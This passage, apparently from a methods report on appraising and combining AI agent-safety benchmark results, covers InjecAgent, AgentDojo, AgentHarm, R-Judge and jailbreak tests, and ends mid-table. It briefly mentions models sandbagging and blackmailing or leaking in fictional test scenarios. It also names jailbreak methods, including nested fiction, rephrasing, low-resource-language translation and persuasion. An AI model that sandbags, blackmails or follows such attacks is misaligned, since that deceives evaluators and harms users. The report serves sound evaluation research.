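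Two of the four columns also give little information about how the models rank. Higher scores in the table are meant to indicate less safe models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as published | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
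| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | missing | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, even though Li and colleagues had switched to its stronger attacks because the basic ones rarely worked. Grok scored 0.02, which is one successful attack out of 50. Llama was the only model with a clearly different score, and W excludes it. The InjecAgent ranking of the other 11 models therefore depends entirely on the one successful attack against Grok.

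On AgentHarm, 10 of the 11 models scored between 0.04 and 0.20. Each model was tested on 50 tasks, so most of their confidence intervals overlap, and only Grok's score is clearly different from the rest. Poor agreement between these columns is therefore weak evidence about whether the benchmarks measure the same thing.

### Is the AgentDojo column upside down?

The AgentDojo scores also look odd next to the InjecAgent scores. Both benchmarks test prompt injection, but GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have 0.00 on one and 1.00 on the other. As published, the scores mean that planted instructions never worked on InjecAgent and always worked on AgentDojo.

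Li and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo attack success rate as one minus "security", which is correct only if a security value of 1 means the attack failed. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *AgentDojo*, describe a security function that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. Invariant Labs, a company that helped develop the benchmark, also describes security as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal". If the software records 1 when the attacker succeeds, the published success rates are failure rates.

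Li and colleagues ran the Inspect Evals version, whose documentation is ambiguous. It defines security as whether the agent "avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal", but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite quantity.

Other results make a reversal plausible. Inspect Evals reports that the same default attack succeeded 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models. A 100% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 would be surprising, because the model resisted many injection attempts in Anthropic's tests. It would also require the agent to complete every task the attacker sets. Debenedetti and colleagues found that GPT-4o never completed the task that combined booking an expensive hotel with emailing out the user's personal information.

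There is also evidence that the column is not reversed. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after being hijacked. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the scores of 1.00. If the column were reversed, Llama 4 Maverick's results would also be hard to explain, since attacks would succeed 8% of the time on AgentDojo and 42% on InjecAgent.

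Li and colleagues also point out that the models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. This supports the view that AgentDojo measures something stable, but it can't show which end of the scale is safe, because reversing all the rankings would leave the correlations between them unchanged.

A reversal is therefore possible but unconfirmed. Someone could check by opening the log of one test in which the agent clearly obeyed the attacker and seeing whether the recorded security value is 1 or 0.

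With the column as published, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench have a rank correlation of −0.53 (on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement), which isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Reversing the column changes the correlation to +0.53.

Reversing the AgentDojo column also raises W from about 0.19 to about 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the claim that the benchmarks don't agree would no longer hold. Both W values are calculated from the rounded scores in the published table, with tied models sharing ranks. The reported W is 0.10, and the difference from 0.19 may come from rounding or the treatment of ties.

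Much of that agreement would come from Grok, which would rank as the least safe model on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the remaining models are tied on InjecAgent, and W for the other three benchmarks is about 0.48. The value expected by chance is 1/3, and the difference isn't significant with ten models. Some disagreement would remain whether high or low AgentDojo scores are the safe ones. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 0.50 on AgentDojo, so attacks succeeded about half the time on either reading, but none succeeded on InjecAgent.

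A synthesis shouldn't use the AgentDojo column, or the W calculated from it, until someone checks the column's direction. Wang and colleagues already cite the 12-model comparison as evidence of low agreement, so any error could spread from one paper to the next.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues had a different problem with small samples. Among their first seven models, those that left more harmful AgentHarm tasks undone tended to be worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge (correlation −0.64). This looked like the familiar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

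With 18 models, the correlation between the two scores was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what you would expect if the scores were unrelated. A correlation as strong as −0.64 occurs by chance in about one in seven sets of this size.

The estimate of +0.02 isn't precise either. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same developer aren't independent, but even if all 18 models were, the 95% margin around a correlation of zero would be about ±0.47, compared with about ±0.75 for seven models. The larger sample removes the reason to believe in a trade-off, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Regardless of this correlation, the benchmarks disagree about individual models, such as the Llama model that came first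 on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge's harmless records.

The email company would most like to know whether InjecAgent and AgentDojo agree, since both test planted instructions, but neither comparison gives a usable answer. The models tested by Li and colleagues scored almost the same on InjecAgent, and the direction of AgentDojo is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that resistance scores on InjecAgent ranged widely, from 0.31 to 0.94, though some models produced many invalid outputs. But they had AgentDojo results for only five models, and they call those results inconclusive.

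In one strong case of agreement, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on prompts from StrongREJECT, a separate test of harmful answers, after adjustment for the models' knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only +0.13 after the same adjustment.

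The shared format could explain some of the agreement, because both tests used AI judges from OpenAI, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only to +0.67. The sample is still small, at 19 models, and the 95% interval is +0.17 to +0.97. The interval included values below zero when they assumed that two models with missing AgentHarm results would have done well.

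### Safetywashing

Safety benchmarks can also agree with each other because they all measure general ability. According to Desai and colleagues, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general ability score. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, report its higher safety scores, and appear to have made progress on safety without doing any specific work on it.

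Later studies support the concern but show that the relationship with ability varies between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to score worse. Over-refusal was distinct from ability.

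The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Wang and colleagues correlated scores on R-Judge with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlation was +0.71 when they gave equal weight to recognising harmful and harmless records, but +0.16 when they counted only the harmless records. The second correlation had been +0.85 in their first nine models, so an early report could have described R-Judge's score on harmless records as little more than a measure of knowledge.

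In the fictional scenarios about blackmail and leaks, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models, but the uncertainty is too large to say that the relationship changed. The 2024 finding is still a good reason to check whether a safety benchmark's scores track ability, but it doesn't justify assuming that every safety benchmark just measures ability.

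A correlation with ability isn't always a defect. An agent may need to understand a message well to notice that a stranger wrote the instructions in it, so better understanding makes the agent safer. The correlation is a problem when a model can fail an item through ignorance or pass it through incompetence. AgentHarm has the second weakness because it gives models credit for leaving harmful tasks unfinished.

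### Which results may share a group

For a synthesis, a group is a set of results that reviewers may treat as estimates of one quantity. The evidence so far suggests four conditions for putting results from different benchmarks in the same group:

1. The benchmarks test the same behaviour under the same kind of pressure. Reviewers should decide this from the items and the scoring rule, not from the title.
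2. Success means the same thing, and the scores point in the same direction. Reviewers should confirm the direction with at least one raw output.
3. The judges are of the same kind, or someone has compared them on the same outputs and found little difference.
4. When the same models take both benchmarks, the rankings agree clearly, and they agree better with each other than with rankings on ability or on other behaviours.

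The fourth condition requires a reasonably large and varied set of models. Thirty independent models seems a sensible minimum, though no standard requires it, because that would reduce the margin of error around a zero correlation to about 0.36. The scores must also differ enough to rank the models.

If two benchmarks meet the first three conditions but nobody has tested the fourth, the review can list their results side by side but not average them. If they fail the first, they belong in separate groups even if their scores correlate perfectly. If they meet all four, the review can average their results, though the results may still vary too much for an average to be useful.

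Applied to the benchmarks above, the rule gives these decisions:

| Results | Same behaviour and pressure? | Evidence from rankings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench and similar over-refusal tests | Yes | Good agreement within the label | One group, if the judges match |
| InjecAgent and AgentDojo | Largely | None that is usable | Side by side, no average |
| AgentHarm and StrongREJECT | No: tool use against written answers | +0.72 after adjustment | Separate groups that support each other |
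| AgentHarm and R-Judge | No: acting against judging | +0.02 for harmless records | Separate groups |
| Refusal and over-refusal | No | Strongly opposed | Separate scores, shown together |
| BBQ accuracy and other bias tests | Doubtful | Closer to reasoning | Keep BBQ accuracy out of the bias group |

The answer for InjecAgent and AgentDojo is only "largely" because their set-ups differ. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that InjecAgent gives the model a single malicious tool output, while an AgentDojo agent has to choose its own tools and finish the user's task. The email company's agent would work more like an AgentDojo agent, so its AgentDojo result deserves more attention than its InjecAgent result, provided the direction is clear.

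Reviewers should set the groups in the protocol before they see the scores, as they do with the rules for updating. They should also repeat the fourth check as new models arrive. InjecAgent's scores could tell apart the older models tested by Wang and colleagues but hardly any of the newer ones tested by Li and colleagues, so a group that was justified for one generation of models may have no evidence to support it for the next.

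## Judging the risk of bias in a benchmark result

Even when two results belong in the same group, one may be systematically wrong. Reviewers have to estimate this risk of bias from the methods, because they can't measure the bias itself without knowing the true value.

Bias is easy to confuse with imprecision, which is random error and shrinks as testers add items. The automated judge in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark flagged as unsafe 37.9% of the sampled responses that people had labelled safe. If Maple and colleagues had tested ten times as many prompts, their margin of error would have narrowed, but the judge would have kept making the same mistakes.

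Poor reporting is separate from bias, since testers may describe a careful test badly or a biased test in full detail. Relevance is separate too, since an unbiased result can be useless to the email company if the test measures the wrong behaviour. A reviewer who combines all these weaknesses into one "quality" grade can't tell whether to look for more data, write to the testers or distrust the result.

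### How RoB 2 works

RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, report that trained reviewers need at least 30 minutes to apply it to one trial report. It has 22 factual prompts, called signalling questions, in five domains:

1. The randomisation process, including whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get.
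2. Deviations from the intended treatment.
3. Missing outcome data.
4. Measurement of the outcome, including whether the people who assessed it knew which treatment each patient had received.
5. Selection of the reported result from several measurements or analyses.

Reviewers answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Many questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. Suppose a streptokinase trial lost track of a tenth of its patients, too many to say that outcomes were available for nearly everyone. Reviewers then look for evidence that the missing outcomes did not bias the result. If they find none, they consider whether a patient's outcome could have affected whether it was recorded. This could happen if staff found it harder to trace patients who had died. Reviewers rate the domain "high risk" if they think this probably happened,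 and "some concerns" if it could have happened but probably didn't.

A flowchart for each domain turns the answers into a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall judgement is normally that of the worst domain, although concerns in several domains can add up to high risk, as Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* The domain judgements aren't summed into a score, because low risk in four domains can't make up for a flaw in the fifth that invalidates the result.

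Reviewers use RoB 2 to judge the risk of bias in a single result rather than in a whole trial. A trial's count of deaths may have a low risk of bias while its pain ratings have a high risk, because the patients who gave the ratings knew their treatment. Judging each result separately suits benchmarks too, since one run can produce both a sound score and a misleading one.

Two related medical tools cover problems that randomised trials don't have. QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic tests, which compare a test's results with a reference standard such as a biopsy. Reviewers check whether the reference standard is reliable, and whether the people who applied it knew the test's result. The human labels used to check an automated judge need the same scrutiny. PROBAST is for studies of prediction models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack. It covers the choice of performance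 measure and overfitting, where a model performs better on the data used to build it than on new data. Both tools assess bias separately from applicability, their term for relevance.

### What exists for benchmarks

No validated equivalent seems to exist for AI benchmark results, and the closest instruments have other purposes. BetterBench's 46 criteria are for grading the benchmark, so the grade is the same however carefully a tester runs the benchmark. *Measuring what matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviews problems of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks. Construct validity affects what a score means, but even a test of the right concept gives a biased result if the model has trained on the answers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is for auditing the tasks, outcomes and reporting of agent benchmarks rather than individual results.

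STREAM applies to particular tests of particular models, but McCaslin and colleagues state that it covers the quality of the reporting, not of the underlying test. To meet one criterion, a developer must report whether anyone compared the automated judge with human graders or other automated judges. A developer who found the judge wrong a third of the time would meet the criterion by reporting that. Other criteria concern the decision that follows the test, such as how much time the developer allowed for interpreting results before release. Reviewers still depend on this kind of reporting, because without it most of their answers about risk of bias would be "no information".

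### A tool adapted from RoB 2

The tool below was adapted for this report. Nobody has tested whether different reviewers reach the same judgements with it, or whether results rated high-risk are less accurate. For every question, a "yes" indicates a lower risk of bias.

| Domain | Signalling questions |
|---|---|
| 1. Items | 1.1 Has someone checked the items and reference answers for mistakes? 1.2 Is it unlikely that the model saw the items in training? 1.3 Did the testers write and choose the items without using the tested model? |
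| 2. Elicitation | 2.1 Did the model run with the settings and safeguards that the result is supposed to describe? 2.2 Did the testers try hard enough to bring out the behaviour? 2.3 If the result compares models or attacks, did each get the same conditions? |
| 3. Missing or invalid outputs | 3.1 Could the judge score nearly all outputs? 3.2 If not, does the conclusion hold both when every missing output counts as safe and when every one counts as unsafe? 3.3 If not, is it unlikely that the gaps are related to safety? |
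| 4. Judge | 4.1 Would a model that gave the same answer every time get the score it deserves? 4.2 Has someone compared the judge with careful human readers on similar outputs? 4.3 Are its errors too small to change the conclusion? |
| 5. Reported result | 5.1 Did the testers choose the metric, items and number of runs before seeing the scores? 5.2 If not, did they report the alternatives? |
| 6. Evaluator's interests | 6.1 Is the evaluator free of any stake in the score? 6.2 If not, can outsiders check the outputs or repeat the test? |

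A domain is at low risk of bias if the answers to its questions are reassuring. A "yes" to an "if not" question makes up for the "no" before it. A domain is at high risk if a "no" could plausibly reverse the conclusion. All other domains, including most with "no information" answers, are rated "some concerns". The overall judgement is that of the worst domain, as in RoB 2. Reviewers should also note whether the bias probably makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

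The sixth domain, conflicts of interest, is the main departure from RoB 2, which has no such domain. Benchmark reports often omit so many settings that reviewers can't see the choices through which an evaluator's interests could bias a result, so those interests need their own domain. Where reviewers can see the choices, the other five domains already cover them, and a separate domain could penalise the same fault twice. As a compromise, an evaluator's interests can raise a result to "some concerns" but never to high risk on their own. Interests can bias a result in either direction, since a developer gains from a low attack success rate and a company that sells protection against attacks gains from a high one.

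Results that nobody published are outside the tool, since there is no result to judge.

### Items, conditions and choice of metric

The judgment for the first domain is often "no information". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical publications by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reports that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was made. Even the size of a dataset can be uncertain. The paper that introduced R-Judge describes 569 records, but Wang and colleagues found 571 in the released files.

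Question 1.3 comes from a mistake that Maple and colleagues found in their own benchmark. They meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks. After running the tests, they noticed that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written the prompts for one attack, and that a version of it was among the eight models they tested. The prompts may therefore have suited this model unusually well.

Maple and colleagues kept the result and calculated how much the overlap could matter. The attack supplied about one eleventh of the model's test prompts. The correction would be largest if every response to this attack was unsafe. In that case, if R is the share of unsafe responses across all eleven attacks, removing this attack would lower the share to (11R − 1)/10, a drop of (1 − R)/10. For a model with an unsafe share of 30%, that is 7 percentage points. They found that the largest possible correction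 would not change the model's grade. However, they had also used this model to choose settings for the attacks in general, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

In the second domain, unequal conditions can reverse a comparison. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One wraps the request in nested science-fiction stories, and the other keeps rephrasing it. The story attack had a success rate of 32% with one response allowed, and the rephrasing attack had 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the story attack's rate was 66% and the rephrasing attack's was 16%. The change also cut the number of separate rephrasing searches from five to one, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal came from the number of responses.

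Question 2.2 matters most when a low score is supposed to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program models to sandbag.

The choice of metric in the fifth domain can even change the sign of a finding. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge scores with how well 18 models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.41 if the R-Judge score counted only harmless records, +0.19 if it gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe ones, and −0.46 if it counted only unsafe ones. A team could have published only the figure it preferred, but Wang and colleagues published all three and called the analysis exploratory, partly because nobody can verify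 when they wrote their plans.

### A good score for always saying "unsafe"

R-Judge's headline score for safe-or-unsafe labels is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

Now take a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it. It catches all the unsafe records, so R = 1. Its precision is simply π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

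F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this was higher than the F1 scores of five of the 21 models with enough valid answers, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

F1 can also give nearly the same score to two models with opposite faults. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the shares in the two columns before it.

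| | F1 | Unsafe records recognised | Harmless records recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0.690 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.70 | about 100% | 4% | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.702 | about 55% | 97% | 0.76 |

The approximate figures are derived from the rounded scores that Wang and colleagues published. If the email company used these models to monitor its agent, Llama-3.1-8B would flag almost everything the agent did, while o3-mini would miss nearly half the dangerous cases. F1 obscures this because its formula does not directly count the harmless records that a model correctly recognises.

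The F1 score for always saying "unsafe" also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. It would be 0.95 if 90% were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were, so reviewers shouldn't compare F1 scores from datasets with different shares of unsafe records.

In the adapted tool, the answer to question 4.1 is "no" if someone uses F1 to show that a model can tell safe from unsafe behaviour. The F1 result is at high risk of bias for that claim, but balanced accuracy from the same run doesn't have this flaw. On a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything should get a full score for refusing them, but that score shouldn't be treated as evidence of good judgement.

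### When outputs are missing

InjecAgent has a different weakness, which is that its robustness score covers only valid outputs, meaning those the scoring program can use. The score is the share of valid outputs in which the model resisted the planted instruction. When Wang and colleagues ran the same 300 items on 22 models, the share of outputs that were valid ranged from 38.7% to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B had only 116 valid outputs, so its score describes little more than a third of the test.

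Reviewers can calculate how much invalid outputs could change a score without guessing what valid outputs would have shown. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 37 attacks, which is 31.9% of its valid outputs. If all 184 invalid outputs count as successful attacks, its score is 37/300, or 12.3%. If they all count as safe, it is 221/300, or 73.7%. The difference between these lowest and highest possible scores always equals the share of outputs that are invalid.

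| Model | Valid outputs | Published robustness | Invalid outputs count as attacks | Invalid outputs count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 253 | 31.2% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4.1-nano seems to beat o3-mini, but its range includes o3-mini's score, so the missing outputs could reverse the order. Llama-3.1-8B's place as second-worst of 18 models isn't certain either. But seven of the other 17 models have a lower bound above its upper bound, so they did better in this sample however one counts the invalid outputs. The company therefore still has good reason to avoid Llama-3.1-8B.

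These bounds leave out sampling error, so they aren't confidence intervals, and the extremes may be unrealistic. An agent that produces a garbled command may do nothing, and counting that output as "safe" is then closer to the truth, though the agent is also useless. But a company's own software might repair the command and carry it out. Ignoring the invalid outputs means assuming that the model would have resisted attacks in them as often as in the valid ones. That is hard to justify here because more knowledgeable models tended to produce more valid outputs (correlation +0.55), so invalid outputs don't seem to occur at random.

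Newer models can have the same problem. In a later round of tests, GPT-5 gave a usable verdict on only 20.1% of R-Judge records, and Wang and colleagues left it out of that analysis. With so many verdicts missing, the bounds for GPT-5 would have been almost 80 points apart.

### One experiment and several judges

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness and without any jailbreak. A request counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 100 answers did. The success rate depended heavily on the judge:

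| Judge | What counts as success | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a written rubric | No refusal, and a specific and convincing answer | 50% |
| A person | Personal judgement | about 42% |

The keyword result doesn't show that Llama 2 helped with every request, because some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. Repeated attempts make at least one such error more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes and its mistakes are independent, a set of 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one false success. At a 5% error rate, the chance is over 99%.

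The fall from 100% to 50% is far too large to be chance, but differences in the judges' standards may not explain all of it. A separate scoring model selected answers, and the paper doesn't fully specify which ones each judge received. The human figure is also informal. The difference between 50% and 42% is only four of the 50 requests.

Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. In the main experiment, which tested eight attacks on three models, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a 96.0% success rate by keyword matching, the highest of the eight attacks, but 2.7% by the Qwen judge, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 selected answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For the science-fiction attack, the classifier found no successes, while the Qwen judge found a 37.3% success rate.

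A model used as a judge may also have helped create the material it judges. Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack, which had the highest average success rate under the Qwen judge, 52.7%, compared with 6.7% under the classifier. The judge may have favoured an attack it helped create. But Qwen3-30B also guided another attack, PAIR, which had a lower success rate under the Qwen judge than under the classifier, so favouritism doesn't explain the pattern in general.

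### Why known error rates may not correct a score

If a judge's error rates are known, it seems possible to subtract its mistakes. Maple and colleagues measured both kinds. Their judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If the true unsafe share is t, the judge should on average report

0.836t + 0.379(1 − t) = 0.379 + 0.457t.

Even a perfectly safe model should therefore appear unsafe 37.9% of the time. Yet the reported unsafe rates were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Solving the equation for the true unsafe rate, t, gives −59% and −42%, which is impossible.

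The error rates evidently don't apply to the whole benchmark. Maple and colleagues measured them on 859 responses to jailbreak attempts, from 15 original prompts and 12 models, while the final test used 264 prompts and eight models. The labelled sample may have contained more borderline answers, and the final test more plain refusals, which a judge rarely gets wrong. This is why question 4.2 specifies similar outputs.

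The labels also have limits. Nine people agreed well on whether each of 40 responses was unsafe (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but one person labelled the rest.

Comparing two rates from the same judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias caused by its errors. If the judge's measured error rates applied equally to plain and jailbroken requests, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as only 4.6. But Maple and colleagues found that responses to jailbreaks were harder to judge. If the judge mislabels safe responses as unsafe more often when requests are jailbroken, the measured unsafe rate will rise even when the model behaves no worse. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough for comparing models.

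### The three results in the tool

These judgements apply to the claims a casual reader would probably draw from the scores: that o3-mini is barely better than always giving the same answer at telling safe from unsafe records, that Llama-3.1-8B resists about a third of planted instructions, and that repetition gets Llama 2 to help with every harmful request.

| Domain | o3-mini, R-Judge F1 of 0.702 | Llama-3.1-8B, InjecAgent robustness of 31.9% | Llama 2, keyword success rate of 100% |
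|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Some concerns: training data undisclosed | Some concerns: training data undisclosed | Low: near-duplicate requests removed |
| Elicitation | Low: official code for all models | Low: official code for all models | Low: common default settings |
| Missing outputs | Low: at least 90% valid | High: 61% invalid | Low: 100 answers per request |
| Judge | High: F1 gives no direct credit for harmless records | Some concerns: no reported check against human readers | High: counts nonsense as success |
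| Reported result | Low: alternatives reported | Low: bounds reported | Low: other judges reported |
| Interests | Low | Low | Low |
| Overall | High | High | High |
| Likely direction | Understates ability to tell records apart | Unclear | Makes the model look less safe |

Each result has a good rating in at least three domains, so averaging the ratings would have made them all look acceptable. The high-risk ratings aren't a criticism of the two research teams, who found these flaws themselves and published better figures beside the misleading ones. A reviewer can use the better figures instead.

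### How far human appraisers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the risk of bias, even with a tool as detailed as RoB 2. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Chintalapati and colleagues had two people assess 20 trials separately, and their answers to the signalling questions had a kappa of 0.40. Both had used software that suggested answers, which may have increased their agreement. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) says that trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 for overall judgements.

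Published judgements aren't a reliable standard either. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers reassessed 46 trials from Cochrane reviews, and their judgements differed significantly from Cochrane's.

The adapted tool would probably do no better at first, because some of its questions, such as whether testers tried "hard enough", leave much to opinion. Written instructions should help. Chintalapati and colleagues cite a study in which such instructions made RoB 2 more reliable. A team could start by having two people rate the same 20 results, discuss every disagreement and turn the decisions into examples. It should then publish its answers to the signalling questions along with the final ratings.

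### Language models as appraisers

Appraisal takes so long that reviewers would like to automate it. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoBBR, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce expert judgements of high, low or unclear risk. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 42.1% on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. When models were given the relevant sentences, the best score on a smaller set of papers was still 49.4%, so finding the right passages was only part of the difficulty.

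Chintalapati and colleagues tested models on RoB 2's individual questions, with the answers grouped into yes, no and no information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.71 across all answers. The strongest models answered "no information" too often, and small uncertainties on individual questions added up to harsh overall ratings. Of 276 trials, the automatic version rated 101 as high risk, while people using the software rated 47 as high risk.

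More recent models had similar trouble. Nyrhi and colleagues gave four models, including OpenAI's o3, the full text of 100 trials and compared their overall RoB 2 judgements with published ones. Agreement was low, with a kappa between 0.06 and 0.13. But people don't agree much better with each other, so the comparison can't show how often the models were wrong. The models were also inconsistent between two runs on the same trials, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.52.

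Agreement can look much better as a plain percentage than as kappa, which corrects for chance. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini matched the reference rating 64.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. People matched it 87.5% to 91.4% of the time, even though the model had the advantage of being given passages that people had already selected. The studies were observational and were assessed with a different tool.

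Huang, Tang and colleagues tested whether ten models followed RoB 2's rules. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 98.88% of the time about which follow-up questions applied, but its answers, domain judgements and overall judgement were all consistent in only 45.13% of cases. Most of the inconsistency seems to come from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where the model's judgement matched its own answers 58% of the time. Multiplying the rates for all five domains gives about 47%, close to the reported 45.13%.

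Software can prevent this failure. In Chintalapati and colleagues' system, the language model answers only the signalling questions, and ordinary code applies the flowcharts. The judgements then always follow from the answers, although the answers may still be wrong.

Models also seem to do better when the answer is stated in the text. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites accuracy above 85% on a simpler checklist that relies on explicit statements, and lower accuracy on RoB 2. In the adapted tool, a model could therefore look up how many outputs were valid, which judge the testers used and who paid for the test, but people should decide whether the judge's errors could reverse the conclusion.

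All these studies used medical or environmental research, and none included the newest models of late 2026, which may well do better. A team checking a model's appraisals of benchmark results would need at least two people to label each result in the test sample. Otherwise, the team couldn't tell the model's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

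## When and how results can be combined

Reviewers should do a meta-analysis, which combines results into a weighted average, only after they have grouped the results by what they measure and dealt with the biased ones. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) advises against starting with a meta-analysis, because the average can mislead badly if the earlier steps went wrong.

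### Common-effect and random-effects models

Statisticians often average failure rates on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit. If an AI model fails f of n items, its log odds of failure are

y = ln(f / (n − f)).

This is zero when the model fails half the items and negative when it fails fewer. The sampling variance of y, which measures how much chance affects it, is roughly

v = 1/f + 1/(n − f).

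To turn log odds back into a failure rate, calculate 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

A common-effect model assumes that all the benchmarks estimate one true failure rate and that their results differ only by chance. Each result y gets the weight w = 1/v, where v is its sampling variance. The average is M = Σwy/Σw, and its standard error is SE = 1/√Σw.

A random-effects model assumes that each benchmark has its own true rate and that the log odds of these rates follow a bell curve with variance τ² (tau squared). Each benchmark's weight is 1/(v + τ²), where v is the sampling variance of its result, so the weights are nearly equal when the true rates differ a lot. The weighted average estimates the centre of the curve.

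The simplest way to estimate τ² starts by adding up how far the k results are from the common-effect average:

Q = Σw(y − M)².

If only chance were at work, Q would be about k − 1. The excess gives two measures of heterogeneity:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

τ² measures how much the true rates differ. I² is the share of the variation in the results that chance doesn't explain. Both count as zero if the results vary less than expected by chance.

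The prediction interval is the range in which the true rate on a new, comparable benchmark should fall. Deeks and colleagues calculate it as M ± t√(τ² + SE²), where M is the random-effects average, SE is its standard error, and τ² is the estimated variance in true rates between benchmarks. The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many results but 4.30 when there are only three.

### A constructed example

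Suppose one AI model fails 4, 12 and 30 of 100 items on three misuse benchmarks. These numbers are invented, but many of the comparisons above have a spread at least as wide.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures out of 100 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Log odds (y) | −3.178 | −1.992 | −0.847 |
| Variance (v) | 0.260 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Common-effect weight | 3.84 (11%) | 10.56 (30%) | 21.00 (59%) |
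| Random-effects weight | 0.767 (30%) | 0.879 (34%) | 0.917 (36%) |

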